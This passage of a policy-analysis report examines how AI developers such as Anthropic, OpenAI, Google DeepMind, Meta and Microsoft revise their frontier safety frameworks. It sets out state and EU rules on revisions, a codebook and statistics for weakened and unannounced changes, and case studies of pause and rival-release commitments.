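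New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeat the Californian rules on yearly review, on publishing a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, and on misleading statements. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their previous level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

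| | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Companies that sign | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every twelve months | At least once a year |
| What a revision requires | For material modifications, the new text and a justification | For every update, the new text and a changelog saying how and why | For material modifications, the new text and a justification |
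| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days | 30 days |
| Who receives it | The public | The AI Office | The public |
| Position in December 2026 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | Applies to signatories | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's law goes further than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office must publish the names of the companies that have filed. California has no such list, and New York's will help settle which companies its law covers.

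The office's power to make rules may matter most for anyone tracking versions. The office can consider additional publication requirements, and the law gives sending frameworks to the office as one example. It might be able to collect every version, and perhaps require developers to itemise their changes as Zhu proposes, without a new statute. In May 2026, State Senator Gounardes, who sponsored the amendments, introduced a further bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), that would set minimum standards for the frameworks.

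A legal minimum can also lead a developer to weaken a voluntary promise. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss how to improve the framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed this to "at least every twelve months", which Microsoft's changelog describes as an adjustment "to align with regulatory obligations". California's law and the European code both set a minimum of one review a year, so Microsoft could have kept its six-month schedule.

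### What is in force, and who enforces it

In early December 2026, California's law was in effect and New York's was about to be. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers have until 1 January to register. A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

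On 11 December 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The White House followed in March 2026 with proposals for Congress that, according to Gallagher, would override state AI laws without creating any federal requirement for safety frameworks. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and New York's preparations in November suggest that the state expected its law to survive. But SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts it, so an act of Congress could still end the 30-day duty.

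In summer 2026 OpenAI, one of the companies the law was written for, asked California to strengthen it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed adding requirements for monitoring models during training and testing and for tighter security throughout development. The additions Engadget describes would not affect the rules on revising a framework.

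It is unclear whether California has yet penalised anyone under SB 53. The attorney general has to bring a civil action to recover a penalty, so anyone tracking developers' commitments can check court records for such a case. A dispute like the one over OpenAI's February 2026 model could lead to one. Finding no cases would be little evidence of whether developers comply, as would a short list of logged breaches.

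### A detailed voluntary policy and a thinner legal one

Anthropic supported SB 53, but it relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, objects that the framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that Anthropic responded to the law by promising as little as possible, and that other companies will do the same. Gallagher also thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because it is easy to satisfy.

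The law gives companies a reason to keep their legally required frameworks short and vague. Breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, but the law sets no minimum for how much the framework must promise. Each precise commitment therefore adds a risk of violation, and a vague one is much safer. A careful lawyer would recommend a short document even to a company that intended to do more.

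There are also more favourable explanations. A company that is still learning how to test its models may want a policy it can revise quickly. Anthropic amended its voluntary policy four times between February and July 2026, and a firm that risked a penalty for each slip might be less willing to write down anything new. The commentator Dean Ball has argued, according to Gallagher, that it may be a strength that the law prescribes so little, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to fix the best standards. The compliance framework may also have to serve more than one regulator. Its changelog refers to "systemic risk", the term in European law, whereas California's statute refers to "catastrophic risk". These explanations are inferences from the laws and the documents, and they don't establish why Anthropic chose to have two policies.

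The two documents may also be less separate in law than they look. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that description, whatever Anthropic calls it. The law's ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about its management of catastrophic risk in general, which could include claims in a voluntary policy. A court might reject both arguments, but an outsider can't safely assume that the voluntary policy has no legal weight.

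OpenAI has also had two policies since 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework. For any company with two policies, the ledger needs a baseline for each and a note of which one the company presents as its framework under the law.

An archive also needs the dates of both the voluntary policy and the compliance framework, because a change to one can lead to a change in the other. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its voluntary policy. Sixteen days later, it revised the compliance framework's threshold for automated AI research, citing alignment with version 3.4 in the changelog. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new text and a justification in time. An edit to the voluntary policy can therefore be the first sign that the binding framework is about to change, which makes it the right time to save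 a copy of the current framework.

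## Comparing two versions, commitment by commitment

After archiving the old text, the new text and the developer's own account of the revision, researchers need to establish what changed and whether the developer disclosed it. Software can mark every altered word, but it marks a corrected typo the same way as a deleted promise. Zhu instead compares commitments, using a written codebook that other people can apply to later revisions.

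### The coding rules

The coder starts by splitting the earlier version into commitments. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the developer, or someone acting for it, and it sets out what the developer must, will, aims to or may do. A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model before release", counts as the strongest kind of commitment, since readers will expect the developer to keep doing it. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests don't count.

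The coder then looks in the later version for each commitment's counterpart, the passage that deals with the same object and the same kind of duty. A new section number or new wording doesn't break the link. After that, the coder reads the later version again for commitments that had no predecessor. Each commitment gets one of six outcomes:

- Retained: nothing material changed.
- Strengthened: it binds the developer more tightly in at least one respect.
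- Weakened: it binds the developer less tightly in at least one respect, even if it is tighter in another.
- Removed: it has no counterpart.
- Relocated: it survives only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations.
- Added: it is new in the later version.

The archive contains a real example for each of the six features that can make a change material.

| Feature | Example |
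|---|---|
| Scope | Meta's framework stopped covering models that only match the most capable ones |
| Trigger or threshold | xAI replaced a numerical limit on a model's rate of dishonesty in a test with a general criterion for acceptable risk |
| Actor | xAI dropped the outside teams that were to attack its safeguards |
| Strength | Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated" |
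| Disclosure | Microsoft set a 30-day limit for publishing material revisions |
| Consequence | Meta changed "Do not release" for high-risk models to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Zhu sorts the wording of commitments into four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". Moving a promise down one level is a material change, even if nothing else changes.

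If a developer promises tests "including" three kinds, dropping one is a material change, because the list helped define what the promise covered. If the three kinds follow "for example" or "such as", they are illustrations, and the developer can drop one without changing the promise.

In the last step, the coder checks each change against the developer's own account of the revision. A change is announced if someone who had read only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account identifies the commitment, or a group of commitments specific enough to find in the text, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if an account exists but doesn't identify the commitment or such a group. A line about "refined processes" is too general to count. If the developer published no account, the coder gives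 the changes a separate code and leaves them out of the rates.

### Three changes and their codes

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set a six-month gap between reviews, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) extends it to twelve. Zhu codes this commitment as weakened. Microsoft's change log mentions only "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu at first treated that as an announcement but later changed the code to partly announced, because "adjusting" could mean more or less often.

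Microsoft's log uses the same verb for a change to its testing. In the 2025 text, Microsoft promised to repeat the in-depth assessment of a model's capabilities at least once every six months. The 2026 text requires a repeat only if the risk profile of the released model changes materially. The log shows that the cadence changed but not that the fixed interval was removed. It also omits an improvement: Microsoft now promises to publish all material revisions within 30 days, whereas before it promised to publish them only "where appropriate".

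The second example comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. It listed three accountability measures: independent audits of test results, access for outsiders, and safety drills. On access, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, omits that sentence. Zhu first coded the commitment as "removed", but three further coding runs all matched it to a successor clause on third-party evaluation, so the final code is "weakened". Under this clause, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The clause doesn't mention governments.

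OpenAI's log has twelve items. In the tenth, the company clearly announces a weakening: it is deprioritising safety drills. None of the twelve mentions outside access, so the log does not disclose that change. Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion from an ordinary reading of the document, and in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* he told readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

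The third example is the promise to update a model's safety case after release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) uses "will" for this promise, while version 3.0, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), uses "may", which is two rungs lower. Under version 3.0, material updates also go to a governance body for review, but only those the company decides to make.

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 of the company's framework. It describes reviews of safety cases before launch but doesn't mention the change to updates afterwards. It also says that the company has "sharpened" its capability thresholds. The threshold for AI research lost its example of a doubling ("e.g. 2x") and its 2020–2024 baseline, and it stopped covering models that could speed up progress but had not yet done so. Under the rule on lists,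 the doubling might be just an illustration that the company was free to drop, but the other two edits are enough to make the change a weakening. Zhu codes it as partly announced because the post mentions the thresholds but describes a different direction of change.

### From codes to a rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. It has two forms:

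Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The gap between them is the share of changes that the developer partly announced.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, had the most material changes of any revision in the study. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version and found 60 material changes to them, plus 26 additions, for a total of 86. Anthropic announced 28 of these, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27.

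Strict rate = (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 58 ÷ 86 = 0.67

Lenient rate = 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31

Anthropic announced some changes, such as ending its unilateral commitment to pause, which it explained at length. It only partly announced a change to what triggers a full assessment of a model. Version 2.2 required one after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic's post gave the new schedule but didn't mention that the fourfold trigger had been removed. Anthropic made other changes without announcing them, such as dropping a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

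Zhu gives a 95 percent confidence interval for each rate. Anthropic's strict rate is 0.67, because 58 of its 86 material changes went unidentified, and the interval runs from 0.57 to 0.76. If Anthropic's way of writing accounts gave every material change the same chance of going unidentified, the interval would be the range of chances that fit reasonably well with that result. Zhu calculates it with the Wilson method, which should produce a range containing the true chance about 95 times in 100. Microsoft's strict rate of 0.86 is based on only 21 changes, so its interval is wider, from 0.65 to 0.95.

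These intervals don't account for coding mistakes. They also treat each change as independent, although someone who omits one change to a section from an announcement will probably omit nearby changes too. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the intervals show.

### Results for twelve revisions

Zhu coded twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, which produced 710 rows, one for each commitment in each comparison. The earlier versions in these pairs contain 536 commitments, of which just over 40% were kept without a material change.

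Eight of the twelve revisions have an account of what changed, and these eight contain 392 material changes. The developers announced 36 percent of the changes, partly announced 34 percent and did not mention 30 percent. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes those partly announced, is 64 percent (interval 59 to 69), and the lenient rate, which excludes them, is 30 percent (26 to 35). In the table, "weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

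| Developer and revision | Type of account | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
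| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | None | 34 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | None | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
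| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

Naver's first framework is public only as an English summary, so some of the nine additions in the later version may already have been in the first framework's full text.

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 were weakenings, or 75 percent, with an interval of 70 to 80 percent. The table adds up to 307 because it includes one more strengthening by Google DeepMind than Zhu's total does, but the share is the same either way. Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 weakenings. Leaving Anthropic out lowers the share to 67 percent, and leaving out any other single developer gives between 73 and 78 percent.

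That share excludes the 173 additions. If additions and strengthenings both count as gains, there are about 250 gains and 230 losses, but a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 revision.

Zhu's count and one reader's overall judgement differ on OpenAI's second framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements", yet Zhu found that 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments weakened them. Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version "clearly better" than the old one, though still "totally inadequate". He thought OpenAI had become clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, which a count of individual commitments could easily miss. The count and an outside reading agree better on Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Zhu found more strengthenings than weakenings, and Frontier Risk's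 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes a stronger security standard and a risk management process that is easier to understand.

Zhu also breaks the rates down by subject. Changes to governance, such as who decides and who reviews, have the highest strict rate, at 78 percent. For triggers and thresholds, the strict rate is 60 percent but the lenient rate is only 18 percent, because companies usually mentioned that their thresholds had changed but often didn't explain how. Some categories are small, such as third-party involvement, with only 17 changes, and Zhu draws no conclusions from the differences.

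The strict rate was 60 percent for the three accounted revisions made before California's SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five made after it. The lenient rate rose from 23 to 35 percent. The share of weakenings, which Zhu calculates across all twelve pairs, fell from 78 to 72 percent.

The two groups contain different companies, so comparing them reveals little about the law's effect. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, and OpenAI only in the earlier one. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent. Accounts might also have been less complete without the law.

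### Lists, narratives and redlines

Zhu's collection contains five Anthropic revisions with redlines, six revisions for which developers listed the changes item by item, four for which they described the changes in prose, and four xAI revisions with no account of the changes. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, going by the versions in METR's *Published company policies*. Three of those revisions have no redline, including the largest, from 2.2 to 3.0.

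Lists did a little better than narratives, with a strict rate of 61 percent compared with 70 percent. To test whether the gap could be chance, Zhu tried all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight revisions as narratives. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 13 percent of these relabellings, so chance is a plausible explanation.

Longer accounts didn't have much better strict rates either. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words and still has a strict rate of 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 has the lowest rate of the eight.

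Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more. Accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). With eight revisions, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. It also shrinks to −0.13 when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes. OpenAI published twelve items for 42 changes and Microsoft six for 21, so both published one item for every 3.5 changes, yet OpenAI's strict rate is 57 percent and Microsoft's is 86 percent. The content of each item probably matters at least as much as the number of items.

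A redline scores zero for unidentified changes by definition, because it shows every edit. Zhu checked the redline of Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 by coding the revision from scratch. Of 61 commitments, 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes. Anthropic's written summaries alone left two of the five unidentified on the strict measure and one on the lenient measure.

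The redline didn't distinguish its six editorial edits from the nine that changed a commitment, and Anthropic didn't state the direction of two of those nine anywhere. For a long revision, a reader with only a redline would still have to do most of the coding. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change with its direction.

### Are weakenings harder to spot?

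On the strict measure, Zhu found that 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings.

| | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partly announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |
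| Total | 187 | 54 |

Developers failed to mention strengthenings and weakenings about equally often, but they described the weakenings they did mention less clearly. They made the direction of change clear for 26 of 38 strengthenings but for only 57 of 126 weakenings. Microsoft's "adjusting" is typical of the partly announced weakenings, where the company says which part changed but not that it became weaker. This can still mislead people, but it is less serious than leaving the change out.

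The statistical evidence for the strict gap is also weaker than it first appears. Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.022). That test treats all 241 changes as independent, an assumption Zhu criticises when comparing the types of account. Comparing changes within each revision avoids part of the problem, and weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. Some of those seven provide very little evidence. OpenAI's revision has only two strengthenings, and Anthropic's version 3.0 has four, with a gap of two percentage points.

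Google DeepMind strongly affects the total. On the strict measure, all 23 weakenings in its two revisions were silent, but only 6 of its 17 strengthenings were. Without these revisions, Zhu's figures show that 65 percent of weakenings and 59 percent of strengthenings were silent, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to about 6. The pattern is strong for Google DeepMind, but the other developers' accounts are only weak evidence of an industry-wide habit.

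### How much depends on the coding

Some of the results depend on choices that another researcher could reasonably make differently, such as the size of the unit. If a company announces changes to a whole section without listing them, splitting that section into more commitments produces more silent changes. When Zhu repeated the count by section, which gave 170 units, the strict rate fell from 64 to 49 percent and the lenient rate from 30 to 20 percent. This method favors developers, because announcing a single change makes the whole section count as announced. When Zhu instead counted a section as silent if more than half of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58 percent.

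Counting every mixed change as weakened also tilts the results toward weakening. This affects 54 changes, including Meta's new rule for high-risk models, which permits a release that the old rule forbade but requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Leaving out all 54 lowers the share of weakenings from 75 to 70 percent. Counting them all as strengthenings would lower it to about 58 percent, so most changes to existing commitments weakened them however the mixed changes are counted.

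The coders are a bigger concern. A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 rows. Zhu then examined 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them and correcting one. The same model then coded every row three more times without seeing the earlier codes. For 249 rows, at least one of these runs disagreed with Zhu's codes, so Zhu reread those rows, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and settled the remaining disagreements.

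These checks changed 125 of the codes for whether a developer had announced a change. Most corrections moved a change from silent to partly announced, which favours the developers. The lenient rate fell from 53 percent to 30, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The lenient rate is a rough estimate, whatever its confidence interval, because it changed so much when the codes were rechecked.

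In a last check, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff considers values below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions.

| Question for the coder | Agreement with Zhu's codes (alpha) |
|---|---|
| Is the change material? | 0.94 and 1.00 |
| What is the outcome? | 0.92 and 0.92 |
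| Is it announced, partly announced or silent? | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The coders agreed closely on what had changed, but much less on whether the developer had announced it. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The two models matched Zhu's codes 94 percent of the time on whether a change was completely silent. The strict rate and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings both depend on how a coder separates announced from partly announced changes. In the sample, however, the two models' strict rates were 52 and 55 percent, close to the 58 percent from Zhu's codes.

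One of the codebook's own examples shows how hard it is to draw that line. OpenAI's second framework lets the company adjust the level of safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. In its log, OpenAI described this as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" in such a case. Zhu uses the change as a model of an announced weakening. A stricter coder could object that readers wouldn't learn from that phrase that the safeguards might be reduced, and would code the change as partly announced, as Zhu did with Microsoft's review interval.

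Zhu wrote the codebook and was the only human coder. Claude models gave similar answers when applying its rules, but similar models could all make the same mistake. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies in the study, so the coding could favor it, although its two revisions have some of the highest shares of weakenings, at 82 and 93 percent. Stelling and colleagues independently found several of the same weakenings at xAI and Google DeepMind, but Zhu used their examples to calibrate the coding, so the overlap is only a partial test of the coding's accuracy.

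Zhu has published the fifty-row sample with its instructions, so a second person could code it without repeating the whole study. For a ledger with fewer entries, two people can code every change separately before comparing their answers. Printing the old passage, the new passage and the relevant line from the developer's account next to each code would also let readers who would code some changes differently recalculate the rate.

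## Following one commitment across many versions

Zhu compares each version of a framework with the one before it. This is the right way to check a developer's account of a revision, because the account describes the same change. But it can't show how much a promise has changed since the developer first made it. For that, a ledger also needs to compare each new version with a fixed baseline.

### Why neighbouring versions hide accumulation

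Several small edits can add up to a large one. A coder who finds no material change between versions 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, may still find one between 1 and 3. Each comparison also starts from the previous version, so if a developer weakens a commitment in one revision and leaves it alone in the next, the coder records it as "retained" in the second comparison.

Once a commitment is removed, it no longer appears in later comparisons. Anthropic's policy looks stable if only versions 3.0 and 3.1 are compared, since 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same. By Zhu's figures, however, only 9 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 reached version 3.0 without a material change. In the revision from 1.0 to 2.0, only 16 of 73 commitments avoided one. At most about nine of the commitments Anthropic made in 2023 can therefore have reached version 3.0 without a material change.

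The remedy is to code every version twice, once against its predecessor and once against the first published text that contains the commitment. The ledger's keeper should fix the baseline by a rule like this before reading the later versions, because picking the strictest text afterwards would guarantee a finding of decline. A commitment added later gets its own baseline. If a commitment disappears, its row stays open so the keeper doesn't mistake its return for a new promise. Each row also has to include the definitions the commitment relies on, since a developer can change what a promise requires by redefining a term.

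The table applies both comparisons to Anthropic's rule on when to assess its models.

| Version | Rule | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months | – | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements | Time limit doubled | Time limit doubled |
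| 3.0, February 2026 | A published risk report on all released models every three to six months | Compute trigger gone; wider report | Compute trigger gone; gap of up to twice the original; wider report |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but the report may describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Slightly older information | All of the above, plus slightly older information |

In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it made the edits because the three-month limit had pushed teams to test often when they could have been improving their tests, and because the 30-day allowance makes it easier to produce a thorough report. Both reasons are plausible. But the last column shows that the fixed number that once forced an assessment is gone, which isn't visible in any single step. Anthropic now publishes an extra analysis between reports if it judges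 a new public model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The column also shows a gain, since the reports cover more than the old assessments did.

A fixed baseline has weaknesses too. If a developer weakens a promise and restores it a year later, the comparison with the baseline shows no change, and only the step-by-step comparison reveals the weaker year. The method also puts developers that began with ambitious promises at a disadvantage, since a company that promised little has little to weaken.

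### Anthropic's promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the matching AI Safety Level (ASL). An ASL is the policy's name for a graded set of precautions. The one exception, which GovAI describes as narrow, was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

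Version 2.0 changed both the rule and the exception. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic couldn't put them in place at once, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu codes this as an unannounced weakening, while Anthropic's changelog describes version 2.0 as maintaining the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Both descriptions have some merit, because a substitute that gives the same assurance doesn't reduce safety, but Anthropic decides whether a substitute meets that standard.

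The change to the exception is easier to judge. The exception had previously required a reckless actor who was about to cause a disaster. Under version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

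The changelog for version 2.1, from March 2025, lists no change to the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still introduces the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures. Its specific rule for training is that if a model in training becomes as capable as one that requires the ASL-3 security standard, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

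Version 2.2 made such a pause less likely without changing this sentence, so a coder who looked only at the pause clause would have recorded it as retained. Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model's weights. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections the same month.

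In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. What remained went into an appendix of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In its current form, the appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
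- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless, so Anthropic has no commitment to delay in that case. The policy's introduction describes a world in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong safeguards. The company writes that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

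Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July 2026, and their changelogs list no change to the two delay commitments. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and the current text says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out. Anthropic called this a clarification, which seems right because the company was always free to pause and "consider" is on the third of Zhu's four levels of strength.

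The edits to the term "highly capable" matter more. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research, so changing the threshold changes when the delay commitments apply. In version 3.0 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic reworded it in versions 3.1 and 3.4, and there are now two ways to cross it. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The other is for AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation, from the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much to the work. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means roughly 81-fold growth, or two years' worth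 in one.

According to the changelog for version 3.4, this second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explains that the threshold should catch the start of runaway acceleration, which has proved hard to define. The new definition may well be better, but it excludes a case that some readers would have counted. This narrows the delay commitments even though their wording hasn't changed.

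No version later than 3.4 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The largest change since version 1.0 is in what obliges Anthropic to stop. In 2023, the company had to stop if it failed to keep up with its own safety procedures. Now the obligation depends on what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to judge this.

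### OpenAI's exception for rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, introduced the clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival's less protected release. OpenAI set conditions when it announced that version. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

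Such clauses spread before Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added its clause six months later, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind allowed itself to weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. If several developers can each cite the least careful one, a single bad release could lead developers across the industry to loosen their safeguards, and each reduction would give the others another reason to do the same. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down if the company applies them strictly.

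In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. Zhu's collection, which dates from September, includes no version after the second, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. A comparison with any new version would need to cover the conditions as well as the clause, because dropping a condition would widen the exception even if the clause stayed the same.

### Google DeepMind's research-speed threshold

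In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the "2x" and the 2020–2024 baseline from its threshold for AI research and left a comparison with "historical rates". Removing the dates may matter more than removing the number, because the baseline could now rise as AI speeds up research, which is what the threshold was meant to detect. Suppose progress had a speed of 1 between 2020 and 2024 and has since risen to 1.5, partly because of AI. Twice the old rate is 2. Someone who takes "historical" to include the recent years, and still thinks of a substantial acceleration as a doubling, would wait until the speed reached 3.

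Anthropic's threshold for the same danger became more precise. It still requires a doubling, and the baseline excludes any period in which AI contributed much. Anthropic has had to reword it twice in five months, so Google DeepMind may have had a practical reason to prefer looser wording. But Anthropic's rewording still left outsiders with a definite standard to argue about.

By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1, from April 2026. These gains may not offset the losses in version 3.0, because they may concern different commitments. Zhu compared 3.1 only with 3.0, so the count doesn't show whether the framework is now stronger or weaker than it was in February 2025. A comparison with version 2.0, or with the first version from May 2024, would settle that.

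### Meta's rule for high-risk models

In February 2025 Meta prescribed "Do not release" for high-risk models, defined as those that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome. Meta changed the condition for stopping a release in its unannounced edit of March 2025. In April 2026 the second version, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's change log quotes both phrases.

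The two phrases make the change sound larger than it may be. The old text also instructed staff to reduce a high-risk model's risk to a moderate level, which suggests that Meta could then have released it. The new text still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to that level, so a model with excellent safeguards might have been released under either version.

The new rule changed the expected outcome of a high result from a refusal to a release with safeguards. Before, someone at Meta would have had to argue for reversing the refusal. Now the decision depends on how demanding Meta is about the evidence. If a later revision dropped the word "strong", comparing it with the version just before would show only a slight weakening, but comparing it with the February 2025 version would show that a ban had become a request for evidence in a few steps.

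### xAI's limit on dishonesty

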